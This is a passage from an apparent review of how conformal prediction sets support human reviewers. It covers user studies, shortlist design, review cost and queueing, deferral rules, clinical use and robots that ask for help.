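On easy corrupted photographs, the order was reversed. People were right 89.6% of the time when shown the model's top choice, 85.7% with its top ten and 79.5% with conformal sets. The first two displays also gave the model's probabilities, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But it suggests that a long list can distract people from a correct answer from the model.

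People's opinions of the sets are a poor guide to how much the sets help. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) reports a smaller experiment in which two groups of 15 people classified 18 images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. One group saw the model's top choice and the other saw a conformal set. The people with sets trusted the model more (8.0 versus 5.9 on a ten-point scale) and found its advice more useful, but both groups were right 76% of the time.

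With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in accuracy. The researchers also picked six images for which the top choice was wrong but the set contained the right class. This should have favoured the sets, which makes the equal accuracy more surprising. On the easiest images, people with sets were more confident than people without them, but no more accurate.

### Making reviewers choose from the set

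A reviewer who sees a set has to decide when to trust it. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes removing that decision by requiring the reviewer to choose a class from the set. This rules out wrong classes outside the set. But if the set omits the true class, the reviewer will be wrong, so accuracy can't exceed coverage.

With a small α, the set rarely leaves out the correct class, but the expert has many classes to choose from. A larger α makes the choice easier by shrinking the set, but more often leaves the expert without the correct class. Straitouri and colleagues look for the α that gives the highest accuracy, rather than aiming for a particular level of coverage.

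They predict accuracy for each α from the expert's record of past confusions, assuming that removing some classes leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Suppose that when the true class is A, an expert answers A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. With the set {A, C}, the expert should be right 0.60/0.70, or 86%, of the time. With {A, B}, the expert should be right 0.60/0.90, or 67%, of the time. Removing B helps much more than removing C because the expert confuses B with A more often.

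In simulations based on real people's answers, the system made over 72% fewer errors than the classifier alone and about 80% fewer than the expert alone. The weak point of these simulations is their assumption about how experts choose. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested the idea on people rather than in simulation.

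The 2,751 participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 classes, giving 194,407 answers in total. Without help, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. In the strict version, participants had to choose from the prediction set. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and name a class outside it. If the set was empty, participants could choose any class in either version.

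The strict version was more accurate at every value of α that gave competitive results. This is surprising, because a free choice can only help a person who uses it well. Suppose 1,000 inputs have sets with 95% coverage. The sets for 50 inputs omit the right answer, so people following the strict rule get all 50 wrong. If people with a free choice get 15 of those right, but get 30 of the other 950 wrong that they would have gotten right under the strict rule, they make 15 more errors overall.

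De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) offer a similar explanation in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*. They write that, in the lenient version, people chose the right class when the set omitted it less often than they chose a wrong class when the set contained the right one. That comparison doesn't quite establish the cause, since people can also pick a wrong class inside the set under the strict rule. To establish it, we would need to know how many right answers people lost by choosing a class outside the set.

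Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also found a way to choose α without modeling the expert. They assume that a person who picks the right class from a set would also pick it from any smaller set that contains it, and that a person who misses the right class in a set would also miss it in any larger one. They can therefore infer from a single answer whether the person would have been right at many other cut-offs.

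With 120 calibration examples, there are 120 possible cut-offs. The method tries the middle one first, uses the answer to fill in the results for at least about half of the others, and repeats this with the rest. It needs about seven answers, instead of 120, to get one result for each cut-off. It then discards the clearly worse ones and starts again. The cut-off it found gave higher accuracy than the one from the earlier model of expert choice.

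The assumption behind this method can't be tested directly, because nobody can answer the same image for the first time under two different conditions. But when the sets contained the right class, people were on average more accurate with smaller ones, except on very easy images.

Forcing reviewers to choose from the set is harder to defend when their review is meant to catch the classifier's mistakes. A specialist who recognises a condition missing from the set would have to record a diagnosis they know is wrong. Straitouri and colleagues accept that experts should be able to switch the restriction off in extreme circumstances. A hospital could also let reviewers choose a diagnosis outside the set but ask them for a reason, which might discourage careless departures without preventing correct ones, though none of these experiments tested that.

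### Better shortlists than conformal sets

A conformal set keeps the classes the model scores as most plausible, but the best set to show a reviewer also depends on which classes that reviewer tends to confuse. De Toni and colleagues show this with an example of three classes, A, B and C, whose true probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%.

When the true class is A, the expert guesses at random among all three classes. When it is B or C, the expert names the correct class 60% of the time and says A the other 40%. If the expert has to choose from the set, the accuracy for different sets is as follows.

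| Set | Expert's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A | 40% |
| A, B | 41% |
| A, B, C | 49% |
| B, C | 60% |

With the usual scores, conformal prediction adds classes in order of probability, so it can produce any of the first three sets but not the fourth. The fourth set is the best because it leaves out A, the most likely class. The expert can't recognise A anyway, and never confuses B and C when A isn't on the list.

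This also shows a danger of choosing sets for accuracy alone. If A were melanoma, the most accurate set would guarantee that every melanoma was misdiagnosed. A medical system would need to weight mistakes by their consequences or always include certain classes, even if that lowered average accuracy.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no method can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The proof links the task to finding a large clique, a group of points in a network that are all connected to each other. Each class becomes a point, and a line joins two classes if the expert never confuses them. A set on which the expert is always right then corresponds to a clique, so a fast way to find the best set would also find large cliques quickly. De Toni and colleagues prove that even guaranteeing a good approximation is NP-hard.

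The result matters less with few classes. Sixteen classes have 65,536 possible sets, which a computer can check one by one. For larger problems, De Toni and colleagues propose a greedy algorithm:

1. Rank the classes by the classifier's probability.
2. Take the top k classes and start with an empty set.
3. Add whichever of those classes raises the expert's estimated accuracy most, or lowers it least, until all k are in the set.
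4. Repeat for every k from one to the number of classes, and keep the best set seen at any point.

Each round ends with the full top k, which is the set conformal prediction would produce at some cut-off. The estimated accuracy of the greedy set is therefore never below that of a conformal set with the same ranking. The estimate relies on the same model of expert choice as before, so the greedy set's real accuracy could still be lower.

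De Toni and colleagues compared the methods on the same 16-class collection of distorted photographs. They built simulated experts from the mistakes real people made without help. The table shows accuracy at four levels of distortion, using the best of four conformal scores at each level.

| Distortion | Expert alone | Classifier alone | Expert with best conformal sets | Expert with greedy sets |
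|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from having a set at all. The greedy sets add at most 1.4 points, even though the algorithm used an exact model of how the simulated experts chose. On artificial data with ten classes, their advantage reached almost five points when the experts were unreliable. A hospital would have to estimate each reviewer's confusions from limited records, and errors in those estimates could easily cancel a gain of one point.

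Conformal sets can also include classes that an expert would dismiss at once. The study of cervical cell images mentioned earlier compared prediction sets with the classes several experts had listed, and found that checks based on coverage overstated the sets' quality. A set that contains the right label still wastes the reviewer's time if its other classes are implausible. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that long lists can also make people less accurate.

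### Several experts

If several reviewers are available, a system can also choose whose answers to use. Paat and Shen (2025) do this in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, using a record of which classes each expert has confused in the past. All the experts first classify the image without seeing the conformal set. The algorithm then measures how strongly their answers support each class in the set and takes the best-supported class as a provisional label.

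The algorithm keeps the experts whose first answer would be more likely than not if that label were correct. Those experts choose again, this time from the conformal set, and the majority decides. For example, if a set contains "cat" and "dog", and four of five experts first say "cat" while the fifth says "frog", the algorithm drops the fifth because "frog" is outside the set.

Paat and Shen tested this in simulations on pictures in ten classes, using real people's answers. With five experts and the weakest of three classifiers, their method was right 98.5% of the time. The classifier alone was right 92.7% of the time, a single expert about 95.2%, and one expert with a conformal set 96.6%. The best earlier method for several experts reached 97.2%.

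These results probably overstate the benefit of choosing experts. The simulation assumes that experts make mistakes independently, but people often find the same pictures confusing. The algorithm also selects experts who already agree with the provisional label, so the final vote will usually confirm it. All five experts have to look at every image before the algorithm can drop any of the experts, which takes a lot of expert time for routine review.

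### Unequal benefits

Prediction sets can raise people's average accuracy but make them worse at recognising some classes. In the preregistered trial, the model was poor at recognising bandages, batteries and a few other objects, and people with conformal sets tended to do worse on those objects than unaided people. For other objects, such as backpacks and candles, people with sets did better than either the model or unaided people.

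The same could happen with groups of patients. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025) ran preregistered randomised trials on three tasks to test whether sets help people equally with different groups. They measured how much the sets raised accuracy for each group, then took the largest difference between these increases. If sets raised accuracy from 80% to 90% for one group and from 70% to 73% for another, the difference would be seven percentage points.

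Prediction sets helped some groups more than others. This gap was wider with a separate cut-off for each group, which gives every group the same coverage, than with one cut-off for everyone. Cresswell and colleagues attribute the wider gap to set size. The model's predictions are less certain for hard groups, so the sets for those groups have to grow to reach the target coverage, while the sets for easy groups can shrink.

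A shared cut-off might give both groups sets averaging two classes, with 94% coverage for the easy group and 86% for the hard one. Bringing both groups to 90% coverage might shorten the easy group's sets to 1.5 classes and lengthen the hard group's to three. Reviewers do better with shorter sets, so the easy group would gain even more than before. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equalizing set sizes across groups instead of coverage.

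That advice makes sense for shortlists but could be dangerous for releases. A group with low coverage may have more wrong singletons, and nobody will catch them if singletons aren't reviewed. A system could use separate cut-offs to decide which patients to release and build the reviewers' shortlists another way, so that it doesn't need one definition of fairness for both purposes.

### Reviewing only the hard cases

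The evidence closest to flagged-only review comes from Babbar and colleagues' second experiment, which tests a method they call D-CP. It defers some inputs to a person without showing a set, and shows sets for the rest. The singleton rule flags inputs based on the model's uncertainty, but D-CP also accounts for whether the person is likely to do better. Babbar and colleagues point out that a large set does not guarantee that an expert can classify the input.

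D-CP trains a classifier with an extra option, "defer", using examples the expert got right and examples the expert got wrong. It then computes the cut-off using only the calibration examples that the classifier would not defer. The coverage guarantee therefore applies to the inputs that get a prediction set.

Removing hard examples also makes the sets smaller. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.10, the ordinary cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If D-CP defers the 20 examples with the highest scores, 79 remain, and the cut-off drops to the 72nd smallest. On CIFAR-100, deferring 20% of the images reduced the average set size from 3.75 classes to 2.36, partly because the images with the largest sets were no longer counted in the average.

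The researchers then showed 15 images to two groups of 30 people. One group saw an ordinary conformal set for every image. The second group saw smaller D-CP sets for 12 images and no set for the remaining three. People were right 76% of the time with D-CP and 67% with ordinary sets, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations. On the 12 images where both groups saw sets, accuracy was 88% with D-CP and 81% with ordinary sets, a difference just short of statistical significance.

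A set that leaves out the right class can mislead a reviewer. The researchers had picked the three deferred images from those whose ordinary sets did not contain the right class. People who saw these sets were free to choose a class outside them, but they chose a wrong class from the set 93% of the time, so they were right at most 7% of the time. The overall averages imply that people who saw no set were right about 28% of the time. Babbar and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Bondi and others that people also make more mistakes when they see a wrong prediction from a two-class model than when the model defers without showing a prediction.

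Three hand-picked images can't show how often this happens, but they help to work out when showing the set is worthwhile. Suppose, as in this experiment, that a set raises a reviewer's accuracy by 5 points when it contains the true class and lowers it by 21 points when it doesn't. Showing the set then helps on average if it omits the true class for fewer than about 19% of the flagged inputs.

A system can have 90% coverage overall and still come close to that limit. If 60% of its sets are singletons and 95% of those are right, wrong singletons account for 3% of all inputs. The remaining misses, 7% of all inputs, fall within the 40% that go to a reviewer, so 17.5% of the reviewer's sets omit the true class. Telling the reviewer that the sets contain the true class 90% of the time would then be misleading.

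Reviewers may well act on such a figure. In the preregistered trial, the researchers told participants the sets' coverage, and participants chose a class from the set about that often. Those told 94% did so 95% of the time, and those told 92% did so 92% of the time. A hospital should therefore measure coverage among flagged inputs and give reviewers that number, or calibrate the shortlists on deferred patients, as StratCP does.

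Reviewers can rely too much on lists that omit the right class, and they can also miss the right class when it is listed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 48% of the people given conformal sets chose all their answers for the corrupted photographs from the sets. For normal photographs, when people with sets answered wrongly, the right class was in the set 60% of the time.

Reviewing only flagged inputs could change people's behaviour in ways these experiments can't measure. Participants saw easy and hard inputs mixed together, so they had no reason to expect every case to be doubtful. Radiologists who know the system flagged a scan might look more carefully, or they might be too ready to see disease. The sessions were also short, and much less tiring than a full day of difficult scans would be. Zhang and colleagues' participants labelled 16 photographs in about 20 minutes, and those in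 the preregistered trial answered 50 or 100 questions after a little practice.

A hospital could study these effects during normal work by showing the set for only a random half of the flagged scans, then comparing reviewers' answers in both halves with later diagnoses. It could also mix some unflagged scans into the queue without marking them. Reviewers would be less likely to assume every scan is doubtful, and their findings on the unflagged scans would help estimate the system's error rate on scans it doesn't flag.

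## When is the review worth its cost?

A review is worth paying for if it costs less than the mistakes it prevents. To compare the two, a hospital or company has to price a missed positive, a false alarm and a review in the same units. If π is the share of inputs that are positive, the average cost per input is

cost = π × (miss rate) × (price of a miss) + (1 − π) × (false alarm rate) × (price of a false alarm) + (review rate) × (price of a review).

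The miss rate and false alarm rate include only mistakes the system makes on its own. A plain threshold classifies every input, so there are no reviews to pay for, but it makes more mistakes.

### The break-even price

In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal set the costs of flagging and of a plain threshold equal and solve for the price of a review:

break-even price = (error costs with the threshold − error costs with flagging) / (review rate).

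Suppose 2% of 10,000 inputs are positive, a miss costs 10 units, and a false alarm costs 1 unit. Flagging sends 30% of inputs to a person. It cuts the classifier's unreviewed misses from 20% to 5% of positives and its unreviewed false alarms from 10% to 4% of negatives.

| | Threshold | Flagging | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed positives | 40 | 10 | 30 × 10 = 300 |
| False alarms | 980 | 392 | 588 × 1 = 588 |
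| Reviews | 0 | 3,000 | |

The 3,000 reviews save 888, so a review is worthwhile only if it costs less than 888/3,000, or about 0.30. Preventing false alarms accounts for two-thirds of the saving, even though a miss costs ten times as much, because there are 49 negatives for every positive.

This price is an average over all 3,000 reviews. If the first 1,500 save 800 and the other 1,500 save 88, each later review saves only about 0.06. At a price of 0.20, flagging all 3,000 still beats the threshold, but the company would do better to stop after the first 1,500.

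If the probabilities are correct and reviewers make no mistakes, the company can instead use Chow's rule, with a separate threshold for each class, to decide whether to review each input. A review that costs 0.20 is worthwhile when the input's probability of being positive is between 2% and 80%. Choosing α for its coverage doesn't ensure that the flagged inputs are the ones in that range.

A review is never worth more than the cost of a false alarm, because the company could instead call the input positive and risk only a false alarm. Rare positives also limit how much reviews can save in total. If 0.17% of card payments are fraudulent and a miss costs 10, approving every payment costs an average of 0.017 per payment. If each review costs 0.50, reviewing more than 3.4% of payments costs more than approving them all.

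A hospital that cannot assign a value to a missed patient can still calculate how many reviews it saves per missed patient. In the lung cancer audit, for every 100 patients, the correction for a changed death rate saved 57.5 reviews but released without review 8.9 patients who died within two years. That is one such patient for every 6.5 reviews saved, a rate few hospitals would accept.

### Reviewer errors

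Reviewers also make mistakes, which lower the break-even price. Suppose the 3,000 flagged inputs include 100 positives and 2,900 negatives. A reviewer who is wrong on 5% of each group misses five positives and raises 145 false alarms, at a cost of 195. The saving falls from 888 to 693, and the break-even price falls from 0.30 to 0.23. At a 10% error rate, the break-even price is 0.17, and above about 23%, even free reviews would raise the total cost. Singh and colleagues report that in their benchmark, flagging saved money only when reviewers were wrong less than 18% of the time.

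The relevant error rate is that of reviewers on flagged inputs, which people tend to find harder than average. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends measuring how often reviewers accept a machine error, how often they change a correct output, how long they take and how many cases they leave unresolved.

Using a single price for every miss can also mislead. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, compared the number and value of fraudulent transactions that a system approved automatically in archived data. In one set of card payments, fraud's share of the approved money was about three times its share of the approved payments. A company that priced each fraud at the value of an average payment would therefore set its break-even price too low.

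### A benchmark on 15 datasets

Singh and colleagues tested flagging on 15 public tables of archived data, including loan, fraud, medical and truck-failure records. The rare class's share ranged from 0.17% to 30% across the tables. The team trained seven types of classifier, none of them a neural network, with three ways of adjusting the probabilities and ten random seeds, for 3,150 runs. They set α at 0.10, the penalty for a miss at 10 and the penalty for a false alarm at 1.

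The first three columns of figures in the table are their averages. The last adds 0.50 for each review.

| Method | Rare-class coverage | Review rate | Reported cost | Cost with reviews at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-tuned threshold | 80.0% | 0% | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| Pooled sets | 30.5% | 12.5% | 0.413 | 0.476 |
| Classwise sets | 92.2% | 38.3% | 0.143 | 0.335 |
| Cost-controlled classwise sets | 97.7% | 71.9% | 0.021 | 0.381 |

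The reported cost of 0.021 cannot include a realistic charge for review, because 71.9% of inputs go to a person and even 0.03 per review would add more than 0.021. If all the reported costs leave out reviews, as seems likely, the cost-controlled method is the cheapest only when a review costs less than about 0.36. Ordinary classwise sets are cheapest from there to about 0.51, and the threshold is cheapest above that. Pooled sets cost more than the threshold even when reviews are free, because they let too many rare cases through without review.

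The paper's text gives different costs from its table. At 0.50 per review, the text reports a cost of 0.313 for the cost-controlled method and 0.510 for the threshold, a saving of 38.6%. The threshold involves no reviews, so its cost should not depend on the price of a review, yet the table lists it as 0.340. The text and the table may average over different runs. Using the table's figures, the cost-controlled method would cost about 12% more than the threshold at 0.50 per review.

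The results for truck failures have a similar problem. Singh and colleagues report that sending 34.1% of cases to technicians cut expected costs by 65.3% compared with the threshold. Only 1.7% of the cases were failures, so clearing every case would have cost 0.17 per case. The reviews alone, at 0.50 each, would have cost the same. So either the reported saving leaves out most of the cost of review, or the threshold did much worse than clearing every case.

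They also report that the break-even price rises from 0.82 to 4.35 as the price of a miss goes from 5 to 50. If a false alarm still costs 1, a price of 4.35 is above the ceiling for any review, which would mean the threshold was badly set, perhaps because the probabilities were wrong. Fixing the threshold would be cheaper than hiring reviewers.

The paper also contradicts itself on isotonic calibration, which adjusts a classifier's probabilities by fitting a rising step function to labelled data. According to the text, this method lowered the review rate for random forests by 6.8 percentage points, but the results show a rise from 26.2% to 41.3%, and rises of 12 to 16 points for boosted trees and logistic regression. A rise is more plausible, because a step function gives many inputs the same score, and ties make prediction sets larger. The benchmark is good evidence that classwise calibration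 protects rare classes, but its reported cost savings are unreliable.

### A fixed α or a fixed budget

With α fixed, the number of flags changes from day to day. If each of 1,000 daily scans has a 30% chance of being flagged, chance alone makes the total vary between about 270 and 330 on most days. A hospital with staff for exactly 300 reviews would fall behind on nearly half of all days. Changes in the mix of patients increase this variation.

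Deng measured such swings in three archives of financial transactions. The study's system approves or blocks transactions only in score ranges that recent audits support, and sends the rest to analysts. It creates the same staffing problem even though it doesn't use prediction sets. The periods in the table are days for online purchases, hours for card payments and longer time steps for Bitcoin transfers.

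| Data | Average review rate | 95th percentile | Periods above 30% | Periods above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online purchases | 24.1% | 32.4% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Card payments | 46.0% | 100% | 55.8% | 40.8% |
| Bitcoin transfers | 43.1% | 54.8% | 99.2% | 10.8% |

A company with enough analysts to review half its card payments would have more analysts than the average workload requires, but would still be short of staff in 40% of hours.

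These workloads include audits of transactions that the system handled alone. On the first test day for online purchases, analysts had 490 transactions to decide and another 308 to audit, so audits made up 39% of their work. Skipping audits doesn't necessarily save time. With a three-day wait for labels, auditing 5% of purchases provided too little evidence to automate more, and the total review rate was 27.0%. Auditing 10% lowered the total to 23.2%, while auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%.

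A fixed review budget keeps the workload steady but lets the risk vary. Suppose a hospital reviews its 300 most doubtful scans each day, and one day the classifier has a 20% chance of being wrong on each of the 450 most doubtful scans. The 150 that nobody reviews will contain about 30 mistakes, no matter how small an α the hospital chose.

Singh and colleagues suggest raising α when reviewers are short of time, and say that coverage will hold at the new target. The standard guarantee supports this only if the choice of α doesn't depend on the inputs about to be classified. Raising α also stops helping once empty sets start to replace singletons.

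*Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes a similar trade within each set by letting the user limit the number of classes and then calculating the resulting miss rate. The method, as described in *Beyond Procedure*, divides each class's nonconformity score by the average of that score and the calibration scores. Suppose there are 99 calibration scores with an average of 0.20, and a new input's three classes score 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90. The ratios are about 0.50, 2.46 and 4.35. Limiting the set to two classes drops the third and gives a miss rate of 1/4.35, or about 23%. Limiting it to one class gives 1/2.46, or about 41%. Average coverage is at least one minus the average of these rates. The limit shortens the list a reviewer reads for each input, but it does not cap the number of inputs in the queue.

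### What waiting does to urgent cases

Waiting times rise steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. Suppose 100 scans arrive each hour and four reviewers can each check eight, or 32 in total. The standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and review times, gives these average waits:

| Review rate | Flagged scans per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 27 | 8 minutes |
| 30% | 30 | 26 minutes |
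| 31.5% | 31.5 | almost 2 hours |
| 32% or more | 32 or more | grows without limit |

A slightly stricter α can turn a short wait for review into a very long one. The break-even price does not include this delay, which may be the most harmful consequence of review for a patient with a stroke.

Most of the evidence on delay comes from simulations of triage software that moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue. A radiologist still reads every scan, so these tools shorten the wait for some patients without reducing the total work. Baruah and Rathore (2026), in *Translating Classifier Scores into Clinical Impact*, ranked head CT scans from a public archive by their estimated probability of bleeding. In their simulated queue, scans with bleeding had a substantially shorter median wait, and the others had minimal extra delay. DI Europe's *AI-Driven Triage Shortens CT Delays for Urgent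 Emergency Cases* describes a simulation on almost 21,000 emergency CT scans. For scans with findings that required action, the median wait fell by about 11 minutes and the 90th-percentile wait by about 43 minutes.

When software moves flagged patients up the queue, the average delay for the others can be small even if those with a different emergency wait much longer. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) simulated a single radiologist who was busy 80% of the time. The software checked scans for blocked brain arteries but not for bleeding around the brain. Patients with a blocked artery saved the most time when the software wrongly flagged about 20% of scans without one. At that setting, patients with bleeding waited up to 15 minutes longer than without the software. With more false alarms, patients with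 a blocked artery saved less time, and the extra wait for patients with bleeding grew to about 50 minutes.

If a hospital put every flagged scan at the front of one queue, scans with both "healthy" and "diseased" in their prediction sets could delay those with only "diseased". Reading the "diseased"-only scans first would avoid this delay, but some patients with ambiguous scans also have the disease, so those scans cannot wait indefinitely.

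An earlier simulation by the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, found that triage software helps most in busy, short-staffed clinics. Real clinics may not get this benefit. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* reports that in a prospective test on nearly 10,000 head CT scans at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, triage software did not speed up reports on scans with bleeding or make radiologists more accurate.

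### Adjusting the threshold to the queue

An extra review does little harm when reviewers would otherwise be idle, but on a busy day it delays every case behind it. The threshold for review should therefore depend on the queue. Lykouris and Weng (2024) make this argument for social media in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. They cite figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month for about 15,000 reviewers, or four million each. A fixed threshold creates long delays when many borderline posts arrive and wastes reviewers' time when few do. Under their rule, a post goes to review if the expected harm from relying on the classifier, multiplied by a chosen weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, this rule did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

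In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) derive the best rule for a language model that can send questions to an expert. Under this rule, the model requests a review when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the delay it adds. In their main experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting question costs 0.03 per round. The expert has a 35% chance of finishing a review in any round. If reviews were instant, the model would request one for any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. With these delays, their formula lowers that threshold in the final round to 69% when the queue is empty and about 27% when five questions are waiting.

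The system also has to learn how reliable the model is, and it can learn only from the answers that experts review. If the first few reviewed answers at some confidence level happen to be right, a naive system may stop requesting reviews at that level and never discover the model's mistakes there. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming that accuracy is low until enough reviews suggest otherwise. They tested the method on simulated streams of questions from existing datasets. Taking the model's confidence at face value worked fairly well on two sets of maths problems. On medical exam questions, where confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, the excess cost of this approach over the best possible rule was 20 to 65 times that of their best learning method. They assume that experts are always right, so real savings would probably be smaller.

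### Choosing which inputs to review

When the number of reviews is fixed, only the order of the inputs matters. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that applying any increasing transformation to a score leaves the selected cases unchanged, so the score has to rank the likely mistakes first but doesn't have to be a correct probability.

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) ranks an AI's diagnoses by whether the AI had gathered enough evidence to make them. In a test on 551 cases, clinicians would review half and the system would accept the rest. Of the accepted cases, 98.9% were diagnosed correctly, and 96.6% of all misdiagnoses went to review. That works out to about 88 misdiagnoses, with 85 in the reviewed half, or one for every 3.2 reviews. If clinicians corrected all 85, review would be worthwhile as long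 as each review cost less than about 31% of the cost of a misdiagnosis.

Confident mistakes are harder to find. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested language models on financial questions, with reviewers able to check 20% of the answers. Selecting answers by scores based on the models' outputs caught 7–25% of the confidently wrong ones, compared with about 20% for random selection. Scores based on the models' internal activity caught 26–40%. A system that flags inputs only when the model looks unsure would also miss many confident mistakes.

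Finding a mistake is also of little use if the reviewer cannot correct it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, score each answer as

review value = (risk of being wrong) × (ease of correction) × (impact) / (cost of review).

They rate a wrong number at 1.00 for ease of correction and 1 for impact, and an overstated claim at 0.09 for ease and 2 for impact. Multiplying these ratings by the risk of error gives 0.16 for a claim with a 90% risk and 0.50 for a number with a 50% risk, so the number goes first if both reviews cost the same.

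Park and colleagues tested this on 720 answers, half of which they had deliberately made wrong, with room for 144 reviews. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both selected wrong answers nearly every time. But only about 43 of the answers chosen by risk were correctable under the benchmark's rules, compared with about 102 of those chosen by review value. No people took part, and ranking by review value left more of the high-impact errors unreviewed. In medicine, a flagged case that one doctor cannot resolve may still need a specialist or another test, so a low score for ease of correction would be a poor reason to skip it.

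Review time matters when some cases take longer than others. Suppose a scan with a 30% chance of error takes 15 minutes to check, and one with a 10% chance takes three minutes. Reviewers would find 1.2 errors an hour checking scans of the first kind and two an hour checking the second, so they should start with the second kind if all errors are equally serious. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* allows the limit on review to be set in reviewer-hours instead of number of cases.

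Reviewers also differ in skill. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) accepts the classifier's answer when the prediction set contains only one class. It sends every other input to the expert whose past answers suggest they can best tell apart the classes in the set. Without a limit on each person's workload, such a rule could send most of the queue to the best expert. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) assigns a whole batch of fraud cases at once, using each analyst's estimated error rates and capacity. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, this method reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%.

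## How far has the method moved from retrospective studies to real use?

Prediction sets have controlled when real robots ask a person for help, but only in experiments. The medical studies described so far, like the preterm birth test by Adetunji and Oyewusi, were retrospective and tested their flags on archived data. A limited search of preprints found no hospital that has tried such flags on new patients as they arrived or uses them in routine care. The search did not cover medical device makers, aviation, driving or other industries, and a company could build a conformal cut-off into a product without publishing it.

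*Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) says that conformal prediction has seen limited use even in research on clinical risk models built from tables of patient data. In theory, the coverage guarantee holds even with a small calibration set, but *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) argues that this presumes frequent recalibration on fresh data, which it considers infeasible in clinics.

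With 20 calibration examples and α = 0.10, about 7% of possible calibration sets would give coverage below 80%. A hospital that recalibrated every week on 20 newly labelled patients would average roughly 90% coverage over time, but one that calibrated only once could keep using a cut-off with much lower coverage. The stricter cut-off described earlier reduces this risk without recalibration, as long as the inputs stay the same.

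### Robots that ask for help

If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, the robot can't know which one they mean. If it picks a metal one, it could start a fire. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, present a system called KnowNo that asks the user in such cases. A language model plans the robot's next step, and a prediction set determines whether the robot can go ahead:

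1. The language model proposes four different next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds option E, which stands for anything not listed.
2. The language model answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the system reads off the probability of each letter.
3. The system keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q, where q comes from labelled examples, as in ordinary split conformal prediction.
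4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose from the remaining options.

The multiple-choice format makes the probabilities comparable because the model scores a single letter for each option. A language model's probability for a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so a long description of a step tends to score lower than a short one, even if both are equally sensible.

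If the right step is missing from the set, the user stops the robot. If the user always answers correctly, the robot can choose a wrong step only when its set omits the right one. Coverage of 85% therefore guarantees that the robot and user together succeed on at least 85% of tasks, but the success rate may be lower on the tasks the robot does alone. If the robot asks for help on 67% of tasks and 15% of all tasks fail, up to 15/33, or about 45%, of the tasks it does alone could fail.

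Ren and colleagues use the same kind of stricter cut-off. They calibrate on 400 examples and allow at most a 1% chance of drawing a calibration set that leaves the success rate below the target. For an 85% target, this means calibrating with α at about 0.11 instead of 0.15. Labelling the 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

Longer tasks need a different calculation, because each action changes what the robot sees next and the steps are therefore not exchangeable. Even with 95% coverage at each of ten independent steps, the chance that all ten sets contain the right step is only 60%. KnowNo instead calibrates on whole tasks, which are exchangeable, and scores each one by its hardest step. If the language model gives the three correct steps of a task probabilities of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.80, the task's score is 1 − 0.40, or 0.60. The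 cut-off calculated from these scores applies to every step of a new task. If the hardest correct step is included, all the others are too, so the guarantee covers the whole task. However, a cut-off loose enough for the hardest steps also includes more wrong options at the easy ones, so the robot asks more questions.

### How often the robots asked

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls after instructions that were vague about the object, number or position. With a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo stayed closer to the target overall than the alternatives did. The most direct comparison was with Simple Set, which adds options until their probabilities reach a chosen total, without calibration. At some success rates, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set. Another alternative ran the language model 20 times with different prompts and counted its answers. It sometimes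 did well but took 20 times as much computing. In some cases, none of the 20 runs picked the right option, so that option got a probability of zero.

Ren and colleagues then tested two real robots. An arm sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's preferences, but the language model had been told only some of those preferences. A mobile robot in an office kitchen picked up objects and put some of them in drawers or bins. The researchers adjusted Simple Set so that it chose correct plans as often as KnowNo.

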